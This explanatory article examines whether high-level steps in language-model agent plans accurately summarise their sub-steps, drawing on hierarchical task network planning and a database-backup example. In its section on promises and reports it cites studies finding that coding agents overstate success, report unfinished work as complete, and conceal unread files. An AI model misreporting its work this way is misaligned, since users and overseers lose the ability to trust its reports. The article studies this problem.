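# Whether high-level steps in language-model plans match the sub-steps beneath them

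## What does it mean for a high-level step to summarise its sub-steps?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text, to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, clicking buttons and reading the results. A long task can take dozens or hundreds of these actions, so many agents also write a short plan in ordinary language, with steps such as "back up the database" or "run the nightly report", and group the detailed actions under those steps. A user without time to read every action relies on the plan to understand the agent's work.

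Several current products work this way. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe a "Plan Mode" for Microsoft Excel in which an agent drafts a plan before it changes the workbook. Their instructions limit the plan to seven one-sentence steps and rule out low-level implementation details, and the agent often makes several edits under a single step. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor also have plan modes. Manus, a general-purpose agent, shows a summary of planned steps alongside a detailed log of every action, according to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025). In *Plover*, a system for operating graphical interfaces, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) divide the work between a planner, which states the steps, and an executor, which turns each step into mouse and keyboard actions.

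The explanation level is the layer of the plan that an interface shows to explain the work. It explains the work only if each step accurately describes what happens beneath it, and readers often have to check this themselves. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems for *DiLLS*. One reported often having to infer by hand whether planned and actual actions agreed, because the logs did not record it.

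### States, actions and methods

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning has the most exact vocabulary for layered plans. It is a branch of automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence concerned with computing courses of action from a formal description of the world. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces HTN planning to a 1975 system called NOAH.

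A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. A primitive action is a step that the agent can execute directly. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold beforehand, and its effects are the facts it makes true (adds) or makes false (deletes). Executing an action produces the next state by a simple rule:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

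A high-level step, which planning researchers call a compound task, cannot be executed directly. The planner has to break it into smaller steps, using a method, which is a stored rule giving one way to do so. The resulting sub-steps are the high-level step's decomposition. If any of these are also high-level, the planner decomposes them in turn. Any more detailed plan that results is a refinement, and a refinement is complete when only primitive actions remain. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes the whole structure as a tree, with primitive tasks as the leaves and compound tasks as the internal nodes. The explanation level consists of steps near the top of this tree.

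One high-level step can have several methods. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) gives the example of a rescue boat that has to explore an island's coast for survivors. One method sends the boat around the full perimeter if it has not explored any of the coast yet. If it has already explored part of the coast, another method sends it along only the rest. A reader who sees only "explore the coast" cannot tell which method the boat is using.

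Language-model agents usually lack a stored library of methods. The model decomposes tasks as it goes, and typically nobody writes down the preconditions and effects. Those terms still apply, because every command an agent runs depends on some facts and changes others, but an outside observer has to work out what those facts are.

### A database backup with two methods

Suppose an agent's plan has two steps, "back up the database" and then "run the nightly report". Three facts matter: whether the database service is running (service_running), whether a backup copy exists (copy_exists), and whether a copy is stored at another site (copy_offsite). The backup step has two methods. Method A exports the database and uploads the copy. Method B stops the service and copies the data folder.

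| Primitive action | Method | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the database | A | service_running | copy_exists | nothing |
| Upload the copy | A | copy_exists | copy_offsite | nothing |
| Stop the service | B | service_running | nothing | service_running |
| Copy the data folder | B | nothing | copy_exists | nothing |

Both methods need service_running at the start. If that is the only fact in the initial state, method A ends with all three facts true. Method B passes through a state where none of them is true and ends with only copy_exists true. The nightly report also needs service_running, so it can follow method A but not method B, even though the user sees the same two lines in both cases.

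### Four questions about one step

Asking whether "back up the database" is a good summary of what the agent does combines at least four questions, and in this example they have different answers.

One question is whether the agent can carry out the step at all. If the service crashed before the agent began, the first action of each method lacks its precondition and the step has no executable refinement. In *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021) define a high-level step as executable in a state if at least one complete refinement can run from beginning to end from that state. The backup step is executable in exactly the states that contain service_running. Even if each step is executable on its own, the plan may not be. The backup by method B and the report are both executable from the initial state, but the report is no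 longer executable once method B has run.

Refinement consistency here means only that the sub-steps under a high-level step bring about the step's stated result. To test it, one takes a decomposition and a starting state from which the agent can execute it, works out the final state, and compares that state with the stated result. If the stated result of "back up the database" is copy_exists, both methods pass. A decomposition that lists last week's backups and writes a line in a log file would fail, even if every action in it ran without an error.

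The words "bring about" matter when yesterday's copy is still on the disk, because copy_exists is then true after any decomposition that leaves the copy in place, including an empty one. Olz and colleagues separate postconditions, which are facts that hold afterwards, from effects, since a postcondition may hold only because it held already. A careful version of the example would use a fact such as "a copy from today exists".

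The test also requires a clearly defined result, which a few words of English rarely provide. A reader who takes "back up" to mean protection against a fire in the server room expects copy_offsite, and on that reading method B fails. Standard HTN planning offers limited help. *HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) proposes a common input language for HTN planners in which a compound task is "simply a task name" with no preconditions or effects of its own. Some researchers add the missing information. Rizzo and colleagues give each goal a separate "succeeded" condition, which their agent checks against the current state. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveys formalisms in which high-level tasks have stated preconditions and effects, along with rules for deciding whether a method "implements" the task's intended meaning.

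A high-level step that passes the consistency test can still have important omitted effects, which are changes made by its sub-steps that it does not mention. Method B, for example, produces the copy but also leaves the service down. Someone who planned with only the short descriptions (the backup adds copy_exists, the report needs service_running) would see nothing wrong with running one after the other. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) raises this problem for planners that treat high-level steps as single actions. Two such steps can appear to form a valid solution, so the planner must find out whether effects missing from their descriptions will cause unavoidable conflicts.

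Some omissions are harmless. Bercher and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves an object by picking it up and placing it somewhere else. Picking up makes the fact "hand open" false and placing makes it true again, so the description of "move" can leave out the hand without misleading anyone about the final state. Similarly, if method B ended by restarting the service, omitting the interruption would not matter for the nightly report, though it might matter to customers who needed the database in the meantime. Method A also has an omitted effect if its stated result is only copy_exists, since it sends a copy to another site. The nightly report does not depend on that, but a company that must keep its customers' data on the premises would want to know. Which omissions matter therefore depends on the later steps and on the reader's concerns.

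*Task-State Governance* (2026) draws a related distinction for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its verifier uses fresh observations of the application to check whether the target was met and whether the agent left a set of protected facts unchanged. The paper contrasts this with plan-centred systems, which inspect the state of the plan and the screen to check whether execution is continuing properly.

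A final question is whether the agent executed the stated sub-steps in the stated order. If the agent lists "export the database, upload the copy" under the backup step, but the export hangs and it switches to method B, it has departed from its sub-steps. The high-level step is still true as worded, because a copy exists. If the agent instead lists method B's sub-steps and follows them exactly, the nightly report fails anyway.

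Published studies often measure something other than refinement consistency, and their labels can obscure this. For example, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's actions complete the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. An agent that exported the database, stopped the service and then uploaded the copy would pass this kind of check, even though it left the service down. The design is reasonable for studying plan-following, but good and bad scores are equally weak evidence of how well the high-level steps describe their sub-steps.

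### Promises and reports

A high-level step such as "back up the database" is a promise about what the agent will do if the agent writes it before the work, and a report of what it did if the agent writes it afterwards.

A standard philosophical illustration of the difference comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and is recounted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the shopper's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and rewriting the list would not fix it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong. Similarly, if an agent promises a backup and a copy is missing, the agent has more work to do. If it reports a backup and a copy is missing, the report is false, and correcting it would at least make it true.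 Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately, and can also complete a task but report it inaccurately.

Interfaces can blur the distinction between a plan and a report. In the Excel prototype of Kumar and colleagues, each step of the plan has a status that changes from "Pending" to "In Progress" to "Done" during execution. The step's wording stays the same, but once it is marked "Done", it describes completed work instead of planned work. The agent that does the work also sets the status, so "Done" is the agent's own claim.

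A summary's claims need to be checked against a separate record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a coding session: the stated plan, the agent's final report, and the log of executed tool calls, which the surrounding software writes instead of the agent. Across 5,115 real sessions, a report covered on average about one in eleven executed actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report only four claims. Summaries are meant to be short, and a report can omit most actions without being false.

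The evidence on accuracy is more worrying. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user's challenge, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment. This is the equivalent, in a report, of a failure of refinement consistency, because the agent performed the actions but the stated result did not follow. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a problem with coverage. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and every model either claimed a complete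 review or did not disclose the gap in most of its incomplete runs.

Comparing a plan with the agent's report may not reveal whether the agent followed the plan. In the sample studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, reports tended to match the log when execution followed the plan. The further execution departed from the plan, the more the reports resembled the plan instead. Their measure is coarse, because it reduces each record to a sequence of six action types, and it covers only coding sessions in which the agent stated a recoverable plan. Still, the result suggests that a plan and a report can agree with each other in the same sessions where the log disagrees with both.

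## Does classical hierarchical planning guarantee the match?

An HTN planner receives an initial state and some high-level tasks, and searches for primitive actions that carry out the tasks. Bercher and colleagues summarise the standard definition of a solution as two conditions. The planner must be able to derive the actions from the initial tasks by applying stored methods, and the actions must form an executable sequence. Methods can leave some actions unordered, and the definition requires at least one ordering to be executable. Finding that ordering can be computationally hard, so Bercher and colleagues use a stricter version in which every ordering the plan allows must be executable.

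These conditions already rule out some bad plans. Suppose an HTN planner had to plan "back up the database" and then "run the nightly report". Method B leaves the service down, so the report cannot run after it and the planner has to choose method A. The planner detects the conflict from the effects of the primitive actions, so nobody needs to list that effect on the backup step itself.

However, neither condition concerns the result of the high-level task. If the user asks only for the backup, method B is a valid solution, and the service stays down. A decomposition that lists last week's backups and writes a line in a log file is also valid if someone has stored it as a method for "back up the database". The compound task is only a name, so the planner has no stated result to check the actions against.

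### The method writer decides what a task means

*Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives HTN planning a formal semantics in which accomplishing a method's sub-tasks counts as accomplishing the task. Compound tasks have no further test of success.

Erol and colleagues made this choice because some tasks are activities, and a description of the final state leaves out what matters about them. Buying a house achieves the goal of having a house, but it does not accomplish the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal, since the traveller ends up where the trip began. For tasks that are about a final state, Erol and colleagues have a separate category, the goal task, and every decomposition of a goal task must end with the stated fact true. Their version of HTN planning therefore guarantees refinement consistency for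 any step that the modeller writes as a goal task. "Back up the database" could be written as an activity or as a goal task, but the guarantee would apply only if it were written as a goal task, such as "achieve: a copy from today exists".

*A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) uses the task of setting up a home entertainment system to show how much meaning can move from the state into the methods. In a model without a hierarchy, the goal is a fact (the television has a signal), and the modeller has to describe how each plugged-in cable passes the signal along. In the hierarchical model, the goal is a task, "connect the Blu-ray player to the television", with one method for a direct connection and another that goes through an intermediate device. This model is simpler because the modeller no longer needs to represent the signal in the state, but if a method routes the cables wrongly,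 the model contains no fact about the signal that would expose the mistake.

Such mistakes happen. Georgievski and Aiello report that SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, was disqualified from the International Planning Competition in 2000. Its domain knowledge was badly written, so it produced plans that did not solve the competition's problems.

Unlike SHOP, language-model agents usually have no stored library of methods that someone could inspect beforehand, and they often learn whether an action is executable by trying it.

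### Giving high-level tasks their own effects

One remedy is to attach preconditions and effects to compound tasks as well. Some early planners did this without checking that the sub-tasks produced those effects. According to Erol and colleagues, Nonlin, a planner from the 1970s, treated a task's high-level effects as true once its sub-tasks were finished, even if no primitive action had produced them. The same sequence of actions could therefore lead to different final states, depending on which task it belonged to. In the database example, listing old backups and writing a log entry would count as creating a copy if the modeller filed those actions under "back up the database", but not if they were filed under "review the backups".

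Researchers therefore proposed rules about which methods a modeller may write for a task with given preconditions and effects. Bercher and colleagues call these rules legality criteria and study them in hybrid planning, which combines HTN planning with causal links. A causal link records that one step supplies a fact that another step needs, and no step in between may undo that fact. A compound task with declared effects can also supply facts. When the planner decomposes the task, it reassigns the link to a sub-step with the same effect.

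**Downward compatibility** is the weakest of the criteria, and it follows almost directly from the need to pass a task's causal links down to its sub-steps. Every declared effect must be an effect of some sub-step, and every declared precondition must match a sub-step's precondition that no causal link inside the method already supplies. Without this rule, whether a method is usable can depend on the order in which the planner works. The method works if the planner decomposes the task before adding links, but not if it adds a link first, because that link then has no matching sub-step to attach to. With the rule, a method is usable wherever its task appears.

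The rule does not constrain the order of the sub-steps, though. A method that exports the database and then deletes the copy is downward compatible with a task that declares copy_exists, because one of its sub-steps creates a copy. Bercher, Lin and Alford point out in *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning* (2022) that under this loose reading, two declared effects of one task could contradict each other, because they don't have to hold at the same time. They add that many hybrid formalisms appear to use this reading.

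Russell and Norvig's rule, from the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, closes that gap. Some sub-step must produce each effect that the compound task declares, and no later sub-step may undo it. The compound task must also declare any sub-step precondition that no other sub-step supplies, so its description lists everything that has to be in place beforehand.

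This is the only rule in the survey that requires a modeller to declare anything, and it applies only to preconditions. It is also awkward when a task has several methods. If a third backup method copied the data from a replica server, the backup task would have to declare that both the main service and the replica must be running, although no single method needs both. A method may then not use all the declared preconditions, which violates downward compatibility, so Bercher and colleagues left the rule out of their formal analysis.

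**Biundo and Schattenberg's rule** (2001) comes closest to the test for refinement consistency described earlier, but it applies to every possible starting state instead of one. If the task's declared preconditions hold in a state and the sub-steps are executable from it, running them must end in a state where all the declared effects hold. The declared preconditions must also be among those of the first sub-step. The original rule covered only methods with a fixed order. Bercher and colleagues extended it to partly ordered methods and added that at least one suitable starting state must exist.

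One benefit is that any finished plan has a single state in which all of the task's declared preconditions hold. The added condition also excludes methods that could never run by themselves, such as one that stops the service and then exports the database, relying on another task to restart the service in between. Bercher and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such methods may be too strict, since another task could restart the service.

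**Qiang Yang's rule** (1990) has three parts:

- Some sub-step must produce each declared effect, and any sub-step that undoes the effect must come before it.
- Some sub-step must need each declared precondition, and no other sub-step may be in a position to supply it beforehand.
- If one sub-step could destroy a fact that another needs, a further sub-step must restore it in between.

Under Yang's rule, a declared precondition can belong to a later sub-step. If uploading the copy needed a network connection, the backup task could declare that precondition under Yang's rule but not under Biundo and Schattenberg's, because the export comes first and does not use the network. However, the preconditions declared under Yang's rule may never all hold in the same state. The rule also does not ensure that the method is executable, since a sub-step may need a fact that nothing in the plan supplies.

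**Young, Pollack and Moore**, in *Decomposition and Causality in Partial-Order Planning* (1994), objected that Yang's requirement that every method be a nearly complete miniature plan was too strong. Their example is the task "get a gift", whose declared effects are that the agent has a gift and that the gift is wrapped. One method makes a gift and wraps it. Another buys one at a shop and leaves the planner to arrange the wrapping in whatever way suits the rest of the plan. Their own rule requires each declared precondition to contribute, through a chain of causal links, to at least one declared effect. Otherwise the planner would waste effort establishing facts the task doesn't need.

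Bercher and colleagues formalise this rule more strictly than the 1994 paper does. Their version adds downward compatibility, so the shop method would be illegal because none of its sub-steps wraps the gift. It also requires a chain leading to every declared effect. Neither addition stops a later sub-step from undoing the effect at the end of the chain.

### The backup step under each rule

To apply the rules to the database example, suppose the backup task has the declared precondition service_running and the declared effect copy_exists. The table shows which methods are then legal under the rules as Bercher and colleagues state them. The last column is the method that exports the database and then deletes the copy.

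| Rule | Method A | Method B | Method B, if the task also declares copy_offsite | Export, then delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward compatibility | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| Russell and Norvig | legal | legal | illegal | illegal |
| Biundo and Schattenberg | legal | legal | illegal | illegal |
| Qiang Yang | legal | legal | illegal | illegal |
| Young, Pollack and Moore | legal | legal only after a correction | illegal | legal |

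Checking method B against these rules exposes a missing precondition. In the current example, copying the data folder has no preconditions, so nothing connects the running service to the copy, and method B has no causal chain. An administrator stops the service before copying because files copied from a running database may be inconsistent, but the table of actions omits this requirement. Adding the precondition that the service is stopped to "copy the data folder" completes the chain. The running service allows the agent to stop it, the stopped service allows the agent to copy the folder, and copying the folder creates the copy. Method B then satisfies all five rules.

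Declaring copy_offsite makes method B illegal because neither of its sub-steps sends anything to another site. Method A remains legal. The original 1994 version of Young, Pollack and Moore's rule would still allow method B, but the planner would have to find another way to get a copy off site before the plan was complete.

The stopped service violates none of the rules. Each rule checks for the task's declared effects among the sub-steps, but none checks whether the task declares all the effects of its sub-steps. A legal decomposition can therefore have any number of undeclared effects, including ones that matter a great deal to the user.

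A modeller cannot easily fix this by declaring more effects. If the modeller declared that the backup task leaves the service stopped, method B would remain legal but method A would not, because nothing in method A stops the service. The declaration can include only effects that every method produces, so the modeller would have to split the task in two to declare this one. Also requiring every lasting effect to be declared would force all methods of a task to have the same lasting effects. "Back up the database" could then no longer cover both A and B, which would remove much of the reason for having a high-level step. Olz and colleagues avoid the problem by inferring effects from a task's possible refinements instead of asking a modeller to declare them.

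### Why declared effects may never hold together

Even the stronger legality criteria do not guarantee that two effects listed for one step are both true when the step is finished, though a reader will naturally assume so. The guarantee fails for two reasons.

One of them, given by Bercher and colleagues, is that a method's sub-steps may themselves be compound tasks with undeclared effects. Suppose "secure the data" has a single method, "back up the database" followed by "free disk space". The parent task declares that a copy exists and that the disk has free space. The declared effects of the two sub-steps, applied in order, produce both facts, so the method satisfies Biundo and Schattenberg's rule. But "free disk space" has a method that deletes large files, including the new copy. That method is also legal, because it frees the space and nothing requires the modeller to declare the deletion.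 Carrying out "secure the data" therefore leaves no copy, even though the task declares one and every method in the hierarchy is legal.

The other reason is interleaving, which applies even if every sub-step is primitive. When two high-level tasks have no fixed order, their actions can be mixed together. Erol and colleagues raise this against Yang's rule, which prevents a method's sub-steps from undoing the task's effects but doesn't restrict the actions of other tasks. Suppose the backup task declares that a copy exists and that the log has a new entry, and its method copies the database and then writes the entry. If a clean-up task deletes the copy between those two actions, each declared effect is true at some point, but the two are never true at the same time. Erol and colleagues see this as part of the difference between a task and an action. For example, how much money someone has left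 after a round trip to New York depends on whether they flew or took the train, and also on what else they did in the city.

Causal links give the copy some protection. If a later step needs the copy, the planner has to link the copy to that step, and no action in a valid plan may delete it before that step uses it. But the planner adds links only for facts that a later step or the goal requires. If a user wants the backup for a disaster that is not in the plan, no link protects it.

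Checking the finished plan instead of the method can give a stronger guarantee. Erol and colleagues allow only primitive actions to change the state, and they write a high-level effect as a constraint that a fact must be true immediately after the task. When the planner decomposes the task, the constraint moves to the state right after the task's last sub-step. If copy_exists and the log entry are constraints on the backup task, they must both be true in that state, so the planner must reject any plan in which the clean-up deletes the copy before then.

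The 1994 algorithm of Young and colleagues seems to achieve something similar. Each decomposition ends with a dummy step whose preconditions are the parent task's declared effects. The plan is complete only when causal links supply all of those preconditions and no other step threatens the links, so the declared effects should all hold when the dummy step is reached. Bercher and colleagues take the dummy steps to disappear during decomposition, and so conclude that the rule does not guarantee a point at which the effects all hold together. The 1994 definitions appear to keep the dummy steps in the plan, so this conclusion may be too pessimistic about the original system.

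Both approaches still cover only the effects that someone wrote down. They would ensure that the copy exists at the end of the backup step, but would not show that the service is down.

### Are compound tasks more than names?

The title of the 2016 paper asks whether compound tasks with preconditions and effects are "more than a name". Bercher and colleagues answer that in theory they are not, at least for the criteria they analysed, which are all of the above except Russell and Norvig's. They measure expressive power by how hard it is to decide whether a planning problem has a solution. In standard HTN planning this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every problem. It remains undecidable when compound tasks can have preconditions and effects, whichever of the criteria the methods must satisfy.

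The proof relies on a construction that also shows how weak the criteria are. It starts with any standard HTN problem, leaves the preconditions and effects of every compound task empty, and wraps each primitive action in a new compound task that also has none. Every method then contains either compound tasks of this kind or at most one primitive action, so it satisfies all of the criteria. The solutions stay the same. In the database example, "back up the database" would decompose into a wrapper for stopping the service and a wrapper for copying the folder. Neither wrapper has declared preconditions or effects, and the hierarchy is legal even though it contains no information about what its high-level steps achieve.

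In their 2022 paper, Bercher, Lin and Alford concluded from this construction that the criteria were "not beneficial", because none seemed to provide useful properties, and left them out of their formalism. That is reasonable for a study of computational complexity. The construction is weaker evidence against the criteria's practical value, because it works by declaring nothing, and a modeller who wants help finding mistakes has no reason to do that.

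The 2022 paper also corrected Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, and Bercher and colleagues have published an erratum. The theorem stated that for problems with no hierarchy, a computer can quickly check whether a given plan is a solution. In fact the problem is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. The original proof included a check that the plan was executable but omitted the check that it was a refinement of the initial plan, and an HTN solution must meet both conditions. The answer about expressive power does not depend on the faulty theorem.

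On practical matters, Bercher and colleagues answer yes to their question. A planner that knows the preconditions and effects of a compound task can discard some unworkable plans before filling in their details, and explanations of a plan can be shorter. The most relevant benefit here is help with modelling. Once the backup task declares copy_exists, the method that only lists old backups and writes a log entry violates all of the rules, and software can report this before anyone runs a plan. Bercher and colleagues note that tools for some hierarchical modelling languages already checked comparable properties, but they found little research on this kind of automated support.

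Such a tool only compares one part of the model with another. If the modeller has recorded that exporting the database always creates a usable copy, but the real export command sometimes writes an empty file, method A is legal under all five rules and the user may still have no backup.

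## What can one step promise when it can be carried out in several ways?

Legality criteria test a description of a high-level step that a modeller has already written. In 2021, Olz and colleagues instead derived the description from the step's refinements. Their definitions assume that every method puts its sub-steps in a fixed order and that the actions of different high-level steps never mix, so the interleaving problem does not arise.

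They begin with the states in which a step can end. Take a high-level step c and a starting state s. Each refinement of c that can run from s leads to a final state. Call the set of these final states R(s, c). For "back up the database", starting from the state where only service_running is true, the set has two members:

R = { {service_running, copy_exists, copy_offsite}, {copy_exists} }

Method A leads to the first and method B to the second. A fact is certain to hold after the step if it belongs to every member of R, and it may hold if it belongs to at least one.

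To describe the step without fixing a starting state, Olz and colleagues consider every state from which the step is executable. A guaranteed effect is a fact that holds after every executable refinement from all of those states, leaving out facts that were true in all of them to begin with. A possible effect is a fact that at least one refinement, from at least one of those states, changes from false to true. Parallel definitions cover facts that become false. The backup step is executable from the four states that contain service_running, and checking them gives this result:

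| Fact | Method A | Method B | Status for the backup step |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy_exists | makes it true | makes it true | guaranteed effect |
| copy_offsite | makes it true | leaves it unchanged | possible effect |
| service_running | leaves it true | makes it false | possible loss |

The copy is the only guaranteed effect. The description now also includes the stopped service as a possible effect, though no legality rule required anyone to declare it.

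Guaranteed effects all hold at the end of the step, but Olz and colleagues warn that two possible effects may never occur in the same state. Sending a copy to another site and stopping the service are both possible here, yet neither method does both. A list of possible effects can therefore suggest a worse outcome than any the agent could cause.

The effects a step guarantees also depend on which starting states are considered. In one of their examples, a truck has the task "get to C" and can drive there directly or through another location. If it starts at A, it always ends at C and is no longer at A. But "no longer at A" isn't guaranteed across all starting states, because the definitions allow an impossible state in which the truck is at A and B at once. Driving from B to C would then leave "at A" true. They suggest excluding such states by using known incompatibilities between facts.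 Computing a step's effects for the agent's actual starting state gives at least as many guarantees as computing them for every state, and often more.

A step can have a guaranteed effect that one of its methods does not produce. Suppose the step "make sure a copy exists" has one method that exports the database and another that checks an existing copy. The checking method can run only if there is already a copy, so copy_exists is true after every executable refinement. It counts as a guaranteed effect because it is not also true in every starting state. Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, discuss a case with this structure and say that every version of the definitions they considered had some weakness.

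The mandatory preconditions inferred for a step are the facts that hold in every state from which it is executable. They are necessary for execution, but they may not be sufficient. For example, if the backup step had a third method that copied the data from a replica server, it would have no mandatory preconditions, because it could run with either server down, but it still could not run with both down.

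### The cost of working out the effects

To test whether a fact is a possible effect of a step, a planner can start with every other fact true, take that step as its only task, and search for a refinement that ends with the fact true. The extra true facts can't block a refinement, because preconditions in this formalism only require facts to be true. To show that an effect is guaranteed, the planner must show that no refinement ends with the fact false, whether the fact started true or false.

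Each answer is therefore about as hard to find as a plan. Olz and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for three restricted kinds of hierarchy, including those where no step can reappear among its own sub-steps. That makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. In general the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

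They also give a shortcut that does run in polynomial time. It ignores the preconditions of primitive actions and uses only their effects and order, so the last action to change a fact determines whether the fact holds at the end. As a result, it includes refinements that could never run. Suppose someone adds a faulty backup method that stops the service and then requests a list of old backups from the service. An exact analysis ignores this method because its second action always fails. The shortcut includes the method, which creates no copy, and so downgrades copy_exists from guaranteed to possible.

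The shortcut errs only on the side of caution. It can miss guaranteed effects and list possible effects that never occur, but any fact it reports as guaranteed holds after the step, provided the step can run. The fact may also have held before the step.

In their 2025 paper, Olz and colleagues measured how much the shortcut loses in 26 domains from the 2020 and 2023 International Planning Competitions. In nearly all of them they used only the first problem instance, because exact answers for most of the other instances took too long. They gave each question to up to three planners in turn, with 30 minutes for each, and the analysis of one instance could last up to 15 days. The analysis still ran out of time in two domains. In eight others the planners left some questions about high-level steps unanswered, so complete exact results for those steps cover 16 domains. One of the main difficulties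 was proving that no refinement exists, which most planners are not designed to do.

In those 16 domains, the shortcut found every mandatory precondition of the high-level steps and every fact they were certain to make false. It recovered only 63.67% of the facts they were certain to make true, or 58.37% when averaged by domain, and hardly any in three of the domains. For individual methods, it recovered 90.66% of such facts overall. The sample leans towards small problems because the exact method could not handle most of the larger ones.

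In the exact results for almost every domain, only a small share of a high-level step's possible effects were guaranteed. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks, the average high-level step could make about 15 facts true and 13 false, but it was certain to make only about two true and one false. Knowing the method used to carry out a step helps somewhat, since the average Barman method could make about ten facts true and was certain to make nearly three true.

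Language-model agents are harder to analyse than these domains because nobody can list all the ways such an agent might back up a database. Each additional way can only shrink the set of facts that are certain to hold afterwards and lengthen the list of possible effects.

### Angelic semantics

A planner has an advantage over someone who reads its plan, because the planner chooses the refinement. Under the angelic semantics that Marthi, Russell and Wolfe described in 2007, a high-level plan is a solution if at least one of its refinements reaches the goal, since the planner can choose that one.

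The name comes from a wider distinction in computer science between angelic and demonic nondeterminism. The newsletter Computer Things explains that under angelic nondeterminism the system always makes the best available choice, so a property holds if at least one possible path satisfies it. Under demonic nondeterminism, a property has to hold even when the system makes the worst choice. People who verify software tend to prefer the demonic version.

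*Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis on the angelic approach, notes that earning a PhD may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. A planner cannot work through all of them, so it needs to know whether a high-level plan works before considering its low-level implementations.

The exact set of reachable states is often too expensive to compute, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe use two approximations. An upper bound contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. A lower bound contains only reachable states but may leave some out. Suppose that only service_running is true at the start, and the planner has these bounds for the backup step:

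- The upper bound contains every state in which copy_exists is true.
- The lower bound contains only the state in which all three facts are true.

The planner can then settle some goals without looking at the methods.

| Goal after the backup | Some state in the upper bound meets it | Some state in the lower bound meets it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy exists | no | no | rejects the plan |
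| A copy is off site and the service is running | yes | yes | commits to the plan |
| A copy is off site and the service is stopped | yes | no | examines the methods |

In the last case, the planner will find that neither method reaches the goal.

The word "guaranteed" has two senses here. A state in the lower bound is guaranteed to be reachable, meaning the planner can get there if it chooses to. A guaranteed effect, as Olz and colleagues use the term, occurs whatever the planner chooses. The lower bound above guarantees that the planner can get a copy off site, but copy_offsite is still only a possible effect of the backup step.

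The bounds must also be correct. If the lower bound includes a state that no refinement can reach, the planner may commit to a plan that cannot work. Olz and colleagues note that the 2007 paper gave no procedure for creating or verifying these descriptions, and suggest that their own inferred effects could help.

### Should a user assume the best or the worst?

The plan "back up the database, then run the nightly report" works on the angelic reading, because method A leaves the service running, but not on the demonic reading, because method B stops the service.

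A similar choice arises in planning for uncertain environments. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) distinguishes optimistic planning, which guarantees only that some effect of an action leads to the goal, from strong planning, which guarantees that all of its effects do. Nobody controls which effect occurs, but an agent chooses how to carry out a high-level step. Assuming a good choice is therefore more reasonable for high-level steps, provided the agent and the user agree on what counts as good.

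The planner's choice of method often won't match what the user needs, and this is the main reason for a user to rely only on what all refinements have in common. The planner chooses whatever suits its goal. If that goal is only that a copy exists, both methods are equally good, and the planner might pick method B because it is quicker, even if the user needs a copy off the premises. A company that must keep its data on the premises has the opposite problem with method A. In both cases the choice meets the planner's goal, but that goal leaves out where the copy is kept, which matters to the user.

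However, a user who relies only on guaranteed effects will often learn very little from a high-level plan. The average Barman step guarantees only a few changes, and an agent that invents its own methods may guarantee nothing, since it could always choose a way of "backing up" that fails to produce a usable copy. The user would then have to read the detailed log, so the short plan would save no time.

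Judging each step in isolation is also too pessimistic when the planner has checked the whole plan. If the nightly report comes next, an HTN planner has to choose method A. Every valid refinement of the complete plan leaves the service running after the backup, so the user can count on that even though the backup step alone does not guarantee it. Only the refinements that fit the rest of the plan then matter, and there may be far fewer of these than there are refinements of one step.

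This argument depends on the planner looking ahead, but a language-model agent may choose a method only when it reaches the step. If the planner and executor are separate, the executor might receive only the instruction "back up the database", with no indication that the report needs the service. If it then chooses method B, the user was wrong to count on the service, even though the planner could have found a refinement that worked.

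A user can reasonably rely on an outcome that is possible but not guaranteed if a later step or the stated goal requires it and the planner has checked that the chosen refinement provides it. For other facts, the user can safely rely only on guaranteed effects and should take any serious possible harm into account. The user can also narrow the agent's options. Adding "leave the service running" to the request rules out method B, so the service keeps running under every permitted refinement. This works only for concerns that the user thinks to mention.

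### When a high-level plan has no refinement

The angelic reading requires that at least one refinement works. Hierarchical planners do not always meet even this requirement, because a plan that looks correct at a high level can fail in every refinement.

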